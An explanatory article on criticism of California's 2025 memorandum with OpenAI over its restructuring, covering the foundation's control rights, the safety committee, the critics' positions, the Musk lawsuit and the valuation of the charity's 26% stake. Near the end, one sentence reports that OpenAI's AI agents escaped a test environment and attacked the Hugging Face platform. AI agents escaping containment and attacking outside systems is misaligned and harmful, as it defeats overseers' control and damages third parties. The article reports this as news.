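# Criticism of California's 2025 agreement with OpenAI over its restructuring

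## What California and OpenAI agreed in October 2025

In October 2025 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, agreed not to oppose a restructuring of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. From 2019 that charity controlled a business that could take investors' money but pay them only limited returns, and OpenAI now wanted to replace the limits with ordinary shares. In exchange for Bonta's agreement, OpenAI made commitments on the charity's control of the business, on safety and on the charity's assets. The two sides recorded these in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated October 27, and OpenAI completed the restructuring the next day. Critics dispute the price the charity received and doubt that anyone can enforce its control.

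In the restructuring, the charity OpenAI, Inc. became the OpenAI Foundation ("the NFP" in the memorandum), and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that directors must weigh alongside shareholders' interests. The foundation and the company share the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

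### Why a state attorney general had a say

A charity has no shareholders who can sue its directors for squandering its property, so state law gives that job to the attorney general. Under California's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, the Attorney General supervises charitable trusts and protects charities' assets. The Act also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or keep assets in California. OpenAI, Inc. was a Delaware corporation with its operations in California, so both states reviewed the restructuring.

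In 2019 the charity transferred property to the business in return for an equity stake, at what OpenAI describes as fair market value based on an independent valuation. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), a May 15 letter to Bonta, identified the charity's assets as "principally" its equity stakes in the business. Any exchange of those stakes for new shares was therefore an exchange of charitable property. In a footnote, OpenAI set aside the question of how far Bonta's authority reached, citing its "productive cooperation" with both states.

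Johnson reported in *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To A For-Profit Company* that a deputy attorney general in Bonta's office wrote to OpenAI on December 6, 2024, to ask how it planned to transfer assets out of the nonprofit. The letter cited clauses in OpenAI's articles of incorporation that irrevocably dedicate its assets to charity.

### The capped-profit structure and two plans to replace it

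OpenAI created its for-profit arm because donations could not pay for the computing power it needed. OpenAI (2019) announced the new entity as a "capped-profit" company and described two safeguards.

Before the restructuring, the nonprofit controlled the business through a manager company that it wholly owned. Not For Private Gain (2025), a group of former OpenAI employees, lawyers and advocates, quoted the operating agreement in a letter to the two attorneys general that May. Under the agreement, the duty to the mission and to OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles, would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit." Investors and employees signed papers accepting this. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the business, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

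The other was the profit cap. Each investor agreed in advance to a maximum return, and everything above it belonged to the nonprofit. For the first round, the maximum was 100 times the investment, so a $1 million investment could return at most $100 million. Later investors negotiated their own caps. According to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the multiple in "single digits" by 2021. In 2019, OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it owed to investors and staff, and the nonprofit was entitled to that excess.

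Altman told Congress in 2023 that, as a further safeguard, the nonprofit would govern AGI if OpenAI built it, and that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, would have no rights to it. Not For Private Gain (2025) cited this testimony in an April 2025 open letter opposing the restructuring.

OpenAI gave up this arrangement to raise money. In a post on December 27, 2024, OpenAI (2024) argued that investors would provide the amount it now needed only in exchange for conventional equity. It later told Bonta that many potential investors had turned down recent funding rounds because of the structure, and that those who did invest had made their funding conditional on changing it. Under the December plan, the business would become a public benefit corporation and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business." The nonprofit would give up control of the business and receive shares at a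 valuation set by independent advisers. It would hire its own staff and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI withdrew that last part. O'Brien and Beaty (2025), in *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*, reported the change for the Associated Press as a reversal of course. OpenAI (2025) attributed it to conversations with civic leaders and the offices of both attorneys general. But OpenAI did not restore the profit cap. Altman wrote that capped profits had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong competitors.

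The May announcement did not say what "control" would mean. Not For Private Gain pointed out that a controlling shareholder ordinarily elects directors and may be able to dismiss them, which is much less power than managing the business. Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation, whoever appoints them, must also balance the public benefit against the interests of shareholders and others the company affects. The group asked the attorneys general to have the mission's priority written into the new company's charter. In October the attorneys general obtained that priority for safety and security matters but not for the rest of the business.

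The table below draws on the comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which the group published in November.

| | 2019 to October 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | Nonprofit manages it through a company it owns | Nonprofit has no control | Foundation appoints the directors and has approval rights on safety and security |
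| Mission and profit | Mission comes first | Directors balance the two | Mission only on safety and security; otherwise directors balance the two |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | Reported stake of about 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Shares reportedly worth about $30 billion | Shares worth about $130 billion (26%), plus a warrant |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No provision | No separate right |

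### The commitments

The California Attorney General's memorandum has 28 numbered paragraphs, and the first 21 list OpenAI's commitments. Under paragraph 1, the Foundation and the company will both keep their headquarters in California, subject to their boards' legal duties.

The Foundation's control of the company rests on a special class of stock, the Class N shares. While the Foundation holds these shares, paragraph 2 gives its board the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The Foundation's board can also remove directors, but paragraph 2 does not describe that power as "sole". Not For Private Gain reported that the company's charter also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares.

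Paragraph 7 adds a list of actions for which the company needs the Foundation's prior written approval:

- changing its corporate governance guidelines;
- amending the charter article that states its mission;
- selling the company or its material assets;
- issuing more Class N shares;
- creating other stock that can vote on directors, with an exception for certain Class B shares;
- amending its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder.

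Paragraph 3 gives the company the same mission as the Foundation. Paragraph 4 commits the company to publishing the OpenAI Charter as the principles it will use to carry out that mission. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does.

Under the mission-only rule in paragraph 8, the company's directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests or any other interest. The usual balancing applies to other issues, such as pricing, hiring and lobbying.

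Paragraphs 9 to 11 concern the Safety and Security Committee. Under paragraph 9, it is a committee of the Foundation's board, not the company's, and the two organizations must sign a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, consistent with earlier practice. The Attorney General gets a copy. Paragraph 9 describes the committee's authority by referring to a resolution of the nonprofit's board from September 15, 2024, which OpenAI had not made public when Not For Private Gain wrote its November statement. Under paragraph 10, the chair must sit on the Foundation's board and not on the company's, but may observe all the company's board and committee meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. The first chair is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Paragraph 11 confirms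 that the committee can require safety measures, including stopping a model's release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The Foundation must notify the Attorney General before materially changing the committee's authority.

Several clauses deal with who sits on the two boards, because they are largely the same people. *Our structure*, a page on OpenAI's website, lists eight Foundation directors after the restructuring, all but Kolter of whom were also to serve on the company's board. Paragraph 14 required at least one more Foundation-only director within a year. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI. He is an observer on the company's board, not a member. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the deal, accepts that his appointment met the requirement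 and counts two Foundation-only directors out of 11.

Paragraph 15 requires most of the company's directors to be independent, meaning they are neither employees nor managers and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The company's board decides who qualifies. Paragraph 21 requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties to each.

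Paragraph 13 requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff time, research access and technology it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two cannot agree on what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. In paragraph 12, which is one sentence long, OpenAI agrees to keep working to reduce risks "to teens and others."

The remaining commitments are about information. The company must publish a report on progress toward its mission at least once a year (paragraph 17). Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet the Attorney General's office twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter, or more often if needed (paragraph 18). Paragraph 19 requires the Foundation to give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, a charter amendment that removes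 or materially weakens the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The Attorney General can hire experts to examine such a transaction and bill the Foundation for the reasonable cost, and a notice that lacks material facts does not count as filed (paragraph 20). Paragraph 19 requires notice but does not make the transaction depend on the Attorney General's approval.

### Who owns the company

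The recapitalization, as the parties called it, exchanged the old capped-profit interests for ordinary shares in the new company. At closing, the Foundation held 26%, which OpenAI valued at approximately $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation appoints the company's whole board despite its minority stake, because that right comes with the Class N shares, not its ordinary stock. It also holds a warrant that entitles it to additional shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

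The memorandum includes neither the 26% nor the warrant. It addresses price only in a phrase in paragraph 22, where the Attorney General relies on OpenAI's representation that the charity is getting "fair or reasonable" financial terms.

### A promise not to object

The memorandum is a contract between Bonta's office and the charity, negotiated after the office investigated the restructuring. No judge reviewed or approved it. People often call it a settlement, but Bonta had not sued OpenAI. In April 2025, his office had declined to join the lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, was bringing to stop the restructuring, as Tong reported in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

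Bonta's commitment is a single sentence in paragraph 22, which says he "shall not object to the Recapitalization," provided that OpenAI left out no material facts, its business did not materially change and the charity's board approved the transaction. He did not certify that the restructuring was lawful. In paragraph 28 he states that he knows of no facts contrary to OpenAI's representations, that he relies "expressly and solely" on them and on the information OpenAI supplied, and that he reserves all his rights.

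Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, whose jurisdiction both sides accept (paragraph 24). The memorandum does not list fines or other remedies for a breach, and it does not determine anyone's rights in other litigation (paragraph 23). It has no expiry date and ends only if both parties agree in writing (paragraph 27).

Delaware reached a similar result on October 28. Its Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review on October 9, 2024, and hired independent counsel and the investment bank Moelis & Company as financial adviser. She then issued a Statement of No Objection with conditions that largely match California's, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). These include the Foundation's power over the company's board, the mission-only rule, the safety committee's authority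 to halt a release and the second Foundation-only director. Delaware law makes the Attorney General the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and her office identified OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity."

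## Who defends the agreement, who opposes it, and what each side wants

### Bonta and Jennings: concessions now, court if needed

The two attorneys general defend the agreement mainly by comparing it with the plan OpenAI first brought them, under which the charity would have given up control of the business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, OpenAI changed that plan after "engagement and prompting" by both offices, and Jennings then spent months on the revised plan. She wanted the safety mission to outrank investors' interests, the nonprofit to stay in control, and OpenAI to treat the nonprofit fairly, both financially and in access to OpenAI's technology.

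Bonta described a year-and-a-half investigation with "extensive negotiations" and listed three results in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025): charitable assets would serve their intended purpose, OpenAI would prioritize safety, and the company would stay in California. The third may have been a small concession. Altman wrote on the day of the closing that he had told Bonta two weeks earlier that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* contrasted this with executives' earlier statements to the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI might leave if it did not get its way. If Altman's account is right, Bonta turned an assurance he already had into a written commitment.

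Both officials also stress that they can still sue. Jennings said that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom." In September 2025, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides, the two wrote to OpenAI's board that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that they would enforce this. Their power to do so depends on the charity's control of the company, because attorneys general supervise charities much more closely than ordinary businesses. Not For Private Gain pointed out that under the first plan, only shareholders could have acted if the company grossly disregarded the mission. In November 2026, Bonta took OpenAI to court over cybersecurity incidents, as he announced in the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

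But the December 2024 plan is an easy standard to beat. Legal experts told Obsolete that OpenAI had to meet a harder legal standard by showing that restructuring would advance the charity's mission.

### OpenAI: a charity with control and more money

OpenAI argues that the change advances the mission, and it made its fullest case before the deal. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations used the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* to ask Bonta to sue OpenAI, halt the restructuring and move the charitable assets to independent nonprofits. OpenAI's lawyers answered on May 15 in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025).

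Their argument begins with the cost of working at the frontier, which they wrote OpenAI must do to influence how AGI turns out. GPT-3, released in 2020, took over 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on capital in 2025 and Google $75 billion. Investors were balking at OpenAI's unusual structure. If OpenAI fell behind, companies with no charitable mission would build AGI instead. On this reasoning, a charity does more good with somewhat weaker control over a leading company than with complete control over one that no longer competes.

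Critics doubt that investors were so reluctant. Luigi Zingales, a professor at the University of Chicago's business school, argued that a cap of 100 times the money invested hardly limits fundraising. But later investors had accepted much lower caps, so his argument is weaker for the investors OpenAI sought in 2025. Obsolete reported that SoftBank approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment once the restructuring was going ahead. That fits OpenAI's account, although OpenAI had agreed to make that money conditional on the restructuring.

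The lawyers base their case on the claim that the restructuring is neither a sale nor a conversion. They argue that the charity exchanges one stake in the business for another and keeps control, so nobody diverts its assets to private use. They say this distinguishes it from the petitioners' precedents. In one, a charity allegedly gave assets to its own members for nothing, and in another, telemarketers raised donations under false pretenses. They also reject a comparison with nonprofit health providers that became for-profit companies in the 1990s, because a statute specific to health facilities governed those cases.

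The lawyers cited the Mozilla Foundation, which controls the for-profit developer of the Firefox browser, to show that a charity may run a business that enriches others. The parallel is imperfect because Mozilla's foundation owns its company outright, whereas investors and employees own 74% of OpenAI Group.

After the closing, Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, defended the agreement partly on financial grounds, arguing that the more the company succeeds, the more the Foundation's shares are worth and the more the Foundation can give away. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health and "AI resilience," meaning technical defenses against AI's risks. He credited the attorneys general with changes that had left OpenAI better off, and called the result the industry's strongest mission-focused governance.

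The warrant links the Foundation's giving to OpenAI's growth and has a 15-year deadline. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this would lead the Foundation to favor speed when the public needed caution.

### Not For Private Gain: contrary to the mission, but better than the first plan

In November 2025, Not For Private Gain called the outcome "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal. These judgments are consistent because the first is relative to the 2019 structure and the second to the December 2024 plan. The group considered the charity's right to approve safety decisions the most important gain.

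The group especially regretted that the nonprofit had lost its right to govern AGI. Because Microsoft's rights now extend to AGI, OpenAI can no longer simply choose not to commercialize it. But the group acknowledged that nonprofit governance of AGI might be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public, and that the attorneys general would have been asking for a significant concession.

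Its assessment of state oversight was mixed. The attorneys general now have less to supervise because the charity controls less of the business. But they have specific promises to enforce and regular meetings where they can ask about them, whereas before they had a general power that they could leave unused.

Accordingly, the group did not ask anyone to undo the deal. It set out what OpenAI should do to make the new structure work:

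- have directors who sit on both boards keep their two sets of duties apart, and report publicly on how they do it;
- appoint a Foundation-only director with relevant expertise;
- choose a chief executive for the Foundation who is independent of the company, which would rule out Altman;
- give the Safety and Security Committee full-time staff and outside experts;
- publish the warrant's terms, the 2024 resolution on the committee's powers, and a plan for honoring the Charter's promise to stop competing and assist another project.

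It asked the attorneys general not to rely on OpenAI's word about compliance, and to require that the committee's major decisions be recorded in writing as they are made.

Two former OpenAI employees gave similar assessments to Obsolete. Page Hedley, who helped organize the group's letters, named two "silver linings": the mission-only rule and the safety committee's power to halt a release. He thought the Foundation's power to hire and fire the company's directors was worth much less, since the two boards were nearly identical. Todor Markov said the outcome was better than he had expected. In his view, the overlap matters somewhat less because the Foundation's directors still owe a legal duty to the mission, so the attorneys general can still act against them.

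### Public Citizen and EyesOnOpenAI: take the assets out

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organization, does not accept that the charity's formal control amounts to real control. In an earlier letter to both attorneys general, it called the nonprofit "little more than a rubber stamp." Its co-president Robert Weissman dated the loss of control to November 2023, when the nonprofit's board fired Altman and then took him back after nearly all of OpenAI's employees rallied behind him. Since then, he said in Public Citizen's *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is ‘Impermissible’*, there had been no evidence of the charity controlling the business and plenty of evidence of the business controlling the charity. He cited the rushed release of the video generator Sora 2 and the announcement that ChatGPT would produce erotica.

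Weissman predicted that the Foundation would behave like a corporate foundation, doing some good but never funding anything that hurt the company. He also expected it to use its controlling votes to side with management, which would protect the company's managers from shareholders and leave them answerable to nobody. He wanted the attorneys general to dissolve the nonprofit and give its resources, including the value of its control over the company as well as its shares, to new charitable organizations.

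EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 California nonprofit, labor and philanthropic groups, also wants the assets under an independent charity. Its model is Blue Cross of California. According to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), that nonprofit health insurer moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and then gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a member of the coalition, complained of "a bazillion conflicts of interest" between the two boards. Another member, Orson Aguilar of the advocacy group LatinoProsperity, said the business still influenced the nonprofit meant to oversee it.

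The coalition renewed its campaign on May 6, 2026, during the trial of Musk's case against OpenAI. In a letter described in the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), it asked Bonta to revisit the deal in light of evidence from the trial. The coalition argued that OpenAI's leaders had judged governance questions by their own gain and that nobody had properly accounted for the charity's assets. It also said that text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives raised doubts about who had picked OpenAI's board. It asked for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sells shares to the public, and for a review of whether the Foundation's governance and its compliance with the memorandum protect those assets.

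Commenting on the letter, Aguilar said the evidence increasingly suggested that OpenAI had withheld important facts while seeking Bonta's approval. Bonta's promise not to object depended on full disclosure, so proof of this could release him from it. But the coalition's public summary of the letter does not identify a withheld fact.

Later that month the coalition sent Bonta a second letter, about OpenAI's contract to buy computing equipment from the chip company Cerebras Systems, which listed Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo among its investors. The coalition wanted Bonta to investigate the contract as possible self-dealing, find out whether OpenAI had kept details from his office and compel it to hand over documents, according to Russell in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*. OpenAI signed the contract about two months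 after the memorandum, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. OpenAI therefore could not have withheld the signing itself in October, although it could have withheld earlier negotiations or investments.

Bonta appears not to have answered either letter publicly. In September 2026 he said that his office was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and called this a top priority (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). But he was responding to safety warnings and to an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, not to the coalition's requests about charitable assets.

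### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk's side objects to the agreement itself. The day after the closing, his lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said that the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring*, 2025). The attorneys general's reviews each took more than a year, so "hastily" is a poor description. But Toberoff had a point about the law, because paragraph 23 of the memorandum leaves other litigation untouched. The agreement therefore could not stop Musk's lawsuit, and a court could still have found the restructuring unlawful.

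Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves and, with Microsoft's help, breached a charitable trust, a binding duty to use his donations for OpenAI's charitable purpose. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported that he wanted $150 billion paid to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure unwound. Legum (2026), in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*, put the sum at $134 billion. Musk also asked for Altman's removal from OpenAI's board.

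The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026. Musk's lawyer Steve Molo told the jury that the defendants "stole a charity." OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's donations came with no conditions and that OpenAI had needed to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. Outside the courtroom, OpenAI accused Musk of trying to "usurp" the authority of the two attorneys general, according to MLex's *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states’ authority over for-profit transition*. Weeks before the trial, OpenAI asked both attorneys general to investigate him for "improper and anti-competitive behavior," according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

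On May 18, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft, as untimely.

The jury answered only the timing questions on its verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) published. It did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman had breached one, or whether the restructuring was lawful. OpenAI therefore defeated the lawsuit without the court approving its conduct. The verdict also did not settle whether an attorney general's claim would be too late, since the deadline at issue was Musk's.

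Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Letting the result stand would set "a precedent to loot charities," he said in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. His odds are poor because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said substantial evidence supported this one. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, said parties can appeal such rulings only in very rare circumstances, because the deadline is usually a clear rule.

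### The subpoenas to critics

During the lawsuit OpenAI also subpoenaed documents from nonprofits that had criticized it. NBC News counted at least seven recipients in October 2025. One was Encode, an AI policy group whose general counsel, Nathan Calvin, had signed Not For Private Gain's letters. Calvin wrote that month that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena for his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He said Musk did not fund Encode, and that OpenAI was using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics while Encode was campaigning for SB 53, a state AI safety law.

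Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side. He said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk, and that subpoenas were an ordinary way to find out. Encode's brief does explain why OpenAI asked about Musk, but it is a much weaker reason to ask for documents about SB 53, which was not at issue in the case. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the episode "doesn't seem great."

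### Where the critics disagree

OpenAI had linked its critics to its competitors before the subpoenas, when its lawyers wrote in the May 2025 letter that the petitioners' positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors who stand to gain from its downfall." A group of former employees did file a brief supporting Musk's lawsuit, and EyesOnOpenAI used evidence from his trial. But Musk has an interest that the nonprofits do not share, because in 2023 he founded xAI, an OpenAI competitor. In February 2025, a group he led also offered about $97 billion for control of OpenAI.

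Bonta's office declined to join Musk's lawsuit, saying that Musk had not shown that doing so would benefit the public and that he seemed to want the charitable assets for his own purposes (Daily Maverick, 2025). Musk's lawyer replied that Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed as it was. At trial, Musk asked for the money to go to charity, but his rival company would still have gained from a court order unwinding OpenAI's for-profit structure.

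The nonprofit critics disagree about the value of the charity's control. Not For Private Gain considers it the main thing the attorneys general preserved. The group had objected to the first plan in *An Open Letter* (2025) because the plan would have transferred control of AGI from a charity to a for-profit company. Public Citizen considers the charity's control a fiction that protects management, and it wants to break up the charity.

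These remedies could work against each other. New charities that received only shares and money would be free of OpenAI's influence, but they could not stop the release of a dangerous model, and the attorneys general would lose much of their power over the company. An independent charity that also received the Class N shares could be free of OpenAI's influence and still stop a dangerous release. EyesOnOpenAI's demand for independent control of the assets would allow this, but its two requests to Bonta in May 2026 were more modest. It asked him to have someone outside OpenAI value the charity's assets and to check whether the people in charge of those assets are independent enough to protect them.

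## Whether a 26% stake was a fair price

The independent valuation EyesOnOpenAI requested would have to compare what the charity gave up with what it received, and the two are very different. The charity gave up an equity share reported at about 2% in 2023, all profits above the investors' caps, and management of the business. In exchange it received 26% of a company worth $500 billion, or about $130 billion, plus the warrant and a narrower form of control.

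Not For Private Gain said it would welcome the exchange if the new shares and warrant matched what the charity could have expected from its old rights, based on the projections OpenAI shows investors, but it thought this unlikely. Nobody outside OpenAI can make this comparison, because OpenAI has not disclosed the caps that applied in 2025 or the number of shares the warrant covers.

### The case that the charity lost out

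Critics base their argument on what OpenAI said about the caps. Greg Brockman, its president, once wrote that if OpenAI succeeded, "all but a fraction" of the value it created would go back to the world. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, concluded that the nonprofit was already entitled to most of OpenAI's future cash and had given up tens or hundreds of billions of dollars by accepting 26%. An OpenAI employee pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was worth almost as much as all of Anthropic, a rival developer. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project replied that, by OpenAI's own account, the stake should be worth about three times as much as Anthropic.

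The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected these arguments in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. He estimated the loss at more than $250 billion and thought a case could be made for over $500 billion. He reasoned that OpenAI is a bet on extreme success, so most of the money it might make lies in futures where profits exceed the caps. He cited the financial columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the old caps totaled only about $272 billion, but thought this was too low even when Levine made it.

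Mowshowitz's totals look too high. He first believed that the $500 billion valuation excluded the nonprofit's share, and later corrected this. If the whole company was worth $500 billion, a loss of $250 billion means the nonprofit's old claim was worth at least $380 billion, or 76% of the company. A loss of over $500 billion is possible only if OpenAI was worth far more than investors valued it at.

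An older tax filing also suggests that the nonprofit had a smaller claim, because OpenAI reported in it that the nonprofit had no "controlled entities" as the tax code defines them. Rose Chan Loui, who directs UCLA's program on nonprofit law, said in Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* that this probably meant the nonprofit was entitled to no more than half of future profits. Half of $500 billion is $250 billion, still nearly twice what the charity received.

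Mowshowitz also questioned Microsoft's share, which Microsoft said was 32.5% before recent funding rounds and 27% afterward. He argued that if the 32.5% excluded the nonprofit's rights, giving the nonprofit 26% should have cut Microsoft to about 24%, so Microsoft gained at the nonprofit's expense. But Microsoft did not say in its statement that the 32.5% excluded those rights. If the figure already accounted for them, new investors' shares could explain the whole drop.

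### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI has a 95% chance of being worth $0.3 trillion and a 5% chance of being worth $4.3 trillion. The average is $0.5 trillion, which matches the October 2025 valuation. Suppose also that the charity's old claim was 2% of the company's value up to the total of all the caps, plus everything above that total.

| | Company worth $0.3 trillion (95%) | Company worth $4.3 trillion (5%) | Average |
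|---|---|---|---|
| Old claim, caps total $1 trillion | $6 billion | $3,320 billion | $172 billion |
| Old claim, caps total $2 trillion | $6 billion | $2,340 billion | $123 billion |
| New 26% stake | $78 billion | $1,118 billion | $130 billion |

The charity gave up $42 billion more than it received if the caps total $1 trillion, but gained $7 billion if they total $2 trillion. It breaks even at about $1.85 trillion, so on these odds, whether the price was fair depends on the undisclosed caps. Levine's estimate of $272 billion would make the old claim worth $233 billion. The true total would have to be almost seven times his estimate for the charity to come out ahead.

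The value of the charity's old claim also depends on the odds of different outcomes. If OpenAI were certain to be worth $0.5 trillion, a charity with $1 trillion in capped claims ahead of it would have had a claim worth only $10 billion. But if the caps were as low as Levine thought, the old claim would be worth more than $130 billion under any odds that gave OpenAI an average value of $0.5 trillion.

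The example leaves out the warrant, because even $4.3 trillion is less than ten times the starting value. It also leaves out dilution, which is the shrinking of existing stakes when a company issues new shares, and discounting, which would reduce the value of profits earned decades from now.

### The control premium

Shares that give their owner control of a company usually sell for more than shares that do not, and the difference is called the control premium. In October 2024, Johnson reported that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen estimated OpenAI's control premium at $30 billion or more. The next day, OpenAI announced a funding round that valued it at $157 billion. Thirty billion dollars is about a fifth of that valuation. At the same proportion, the premium on a $500 billion valuation would be around $100 billion.

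But Weissman was pricing a complete transfer of control. The charity kept some control, so any premium should cover only what it lost, mainly day-to-day management of the business and the right to govern AGI.

Investors wanted the charity's control reduced. The terms of the October 2024 funding round required OpenAI to repay $6.6 billion with 9% interest if it did not change its structure within two years. Michael Labriola, a lawyer who had advised another AI company on fundraising, told Transformer that removing the charity's control would make OpenAI significantly more valuable to investors.

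Lawyers disagree about whether the nonprofit had to be paid for control. Karen Blackistone, general counsel of an investment firm, said the law did not require a separate payment for control on top of the nonprofit's share of the company's value. Chan Loui and her UCLA colleague Jill Horwitz said the nonprofit was owed compensation for everything of value it lost, including control and the business's dedication to charitable purposes. In their view, the worked example understates the nonprofit's loss because it counts only money.

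### How well the replies hold up

Defenders can point out that the old claim paid almost nothing unless OpenAI succeeded spectacularly. In the worked example, the new stake leaves the charity $72 billion better off 95% of the time. Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, similarly wrote that the nonprofit now had a "direct path to major resources before AGI arrives." A charity may reasonably prefer dependable money, and its third trillion dollars would probably do less good than its first. Partly for this reason, Mowshowitz himself dismissed the journalist Garrison Lovely's $30.9 trillion valuation of an OpenAI that had built AGI as "deeply silly."

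But OpenAI's mission is about what happens if AGI succeeds, and in that case the charity gave up the most. Besides raising money for charity, the caps also served to limit how much influence investors would have if OpenAI became exceptionally powerful, as Not For Private Gain (2026) noted in a September follow-up.

The benefit of earlier money also depends on the Foundation spending it. The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, less than 1% of its assets by Not For Private Gain's calculation. Private foundations have to spend 5%, but the OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation, so the requirement does not apply to it. By December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*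 (2026), a Chinese-language report.

Another defense is that the charity did far better than early reports suggested. In January 2025 the press put its proposed stake at about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on which of two valuations is used. The attorneys general deserve some credit for the increase to 26%. But an opening offer doesn't show what the property was worth, and Mowshowitz compared the result to talking a mugger down to half your money.

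The stake has also gained value on paper. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a December 2026 New York Times report on the Foundation's first tax filing since the restructuring. At the end of 2025, the Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, which made it the largest charity in the United States by assets. At the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026, a lawyer for Microsoft put the stake at $200 billion, and Not For Private Gain used a similar figure in September.

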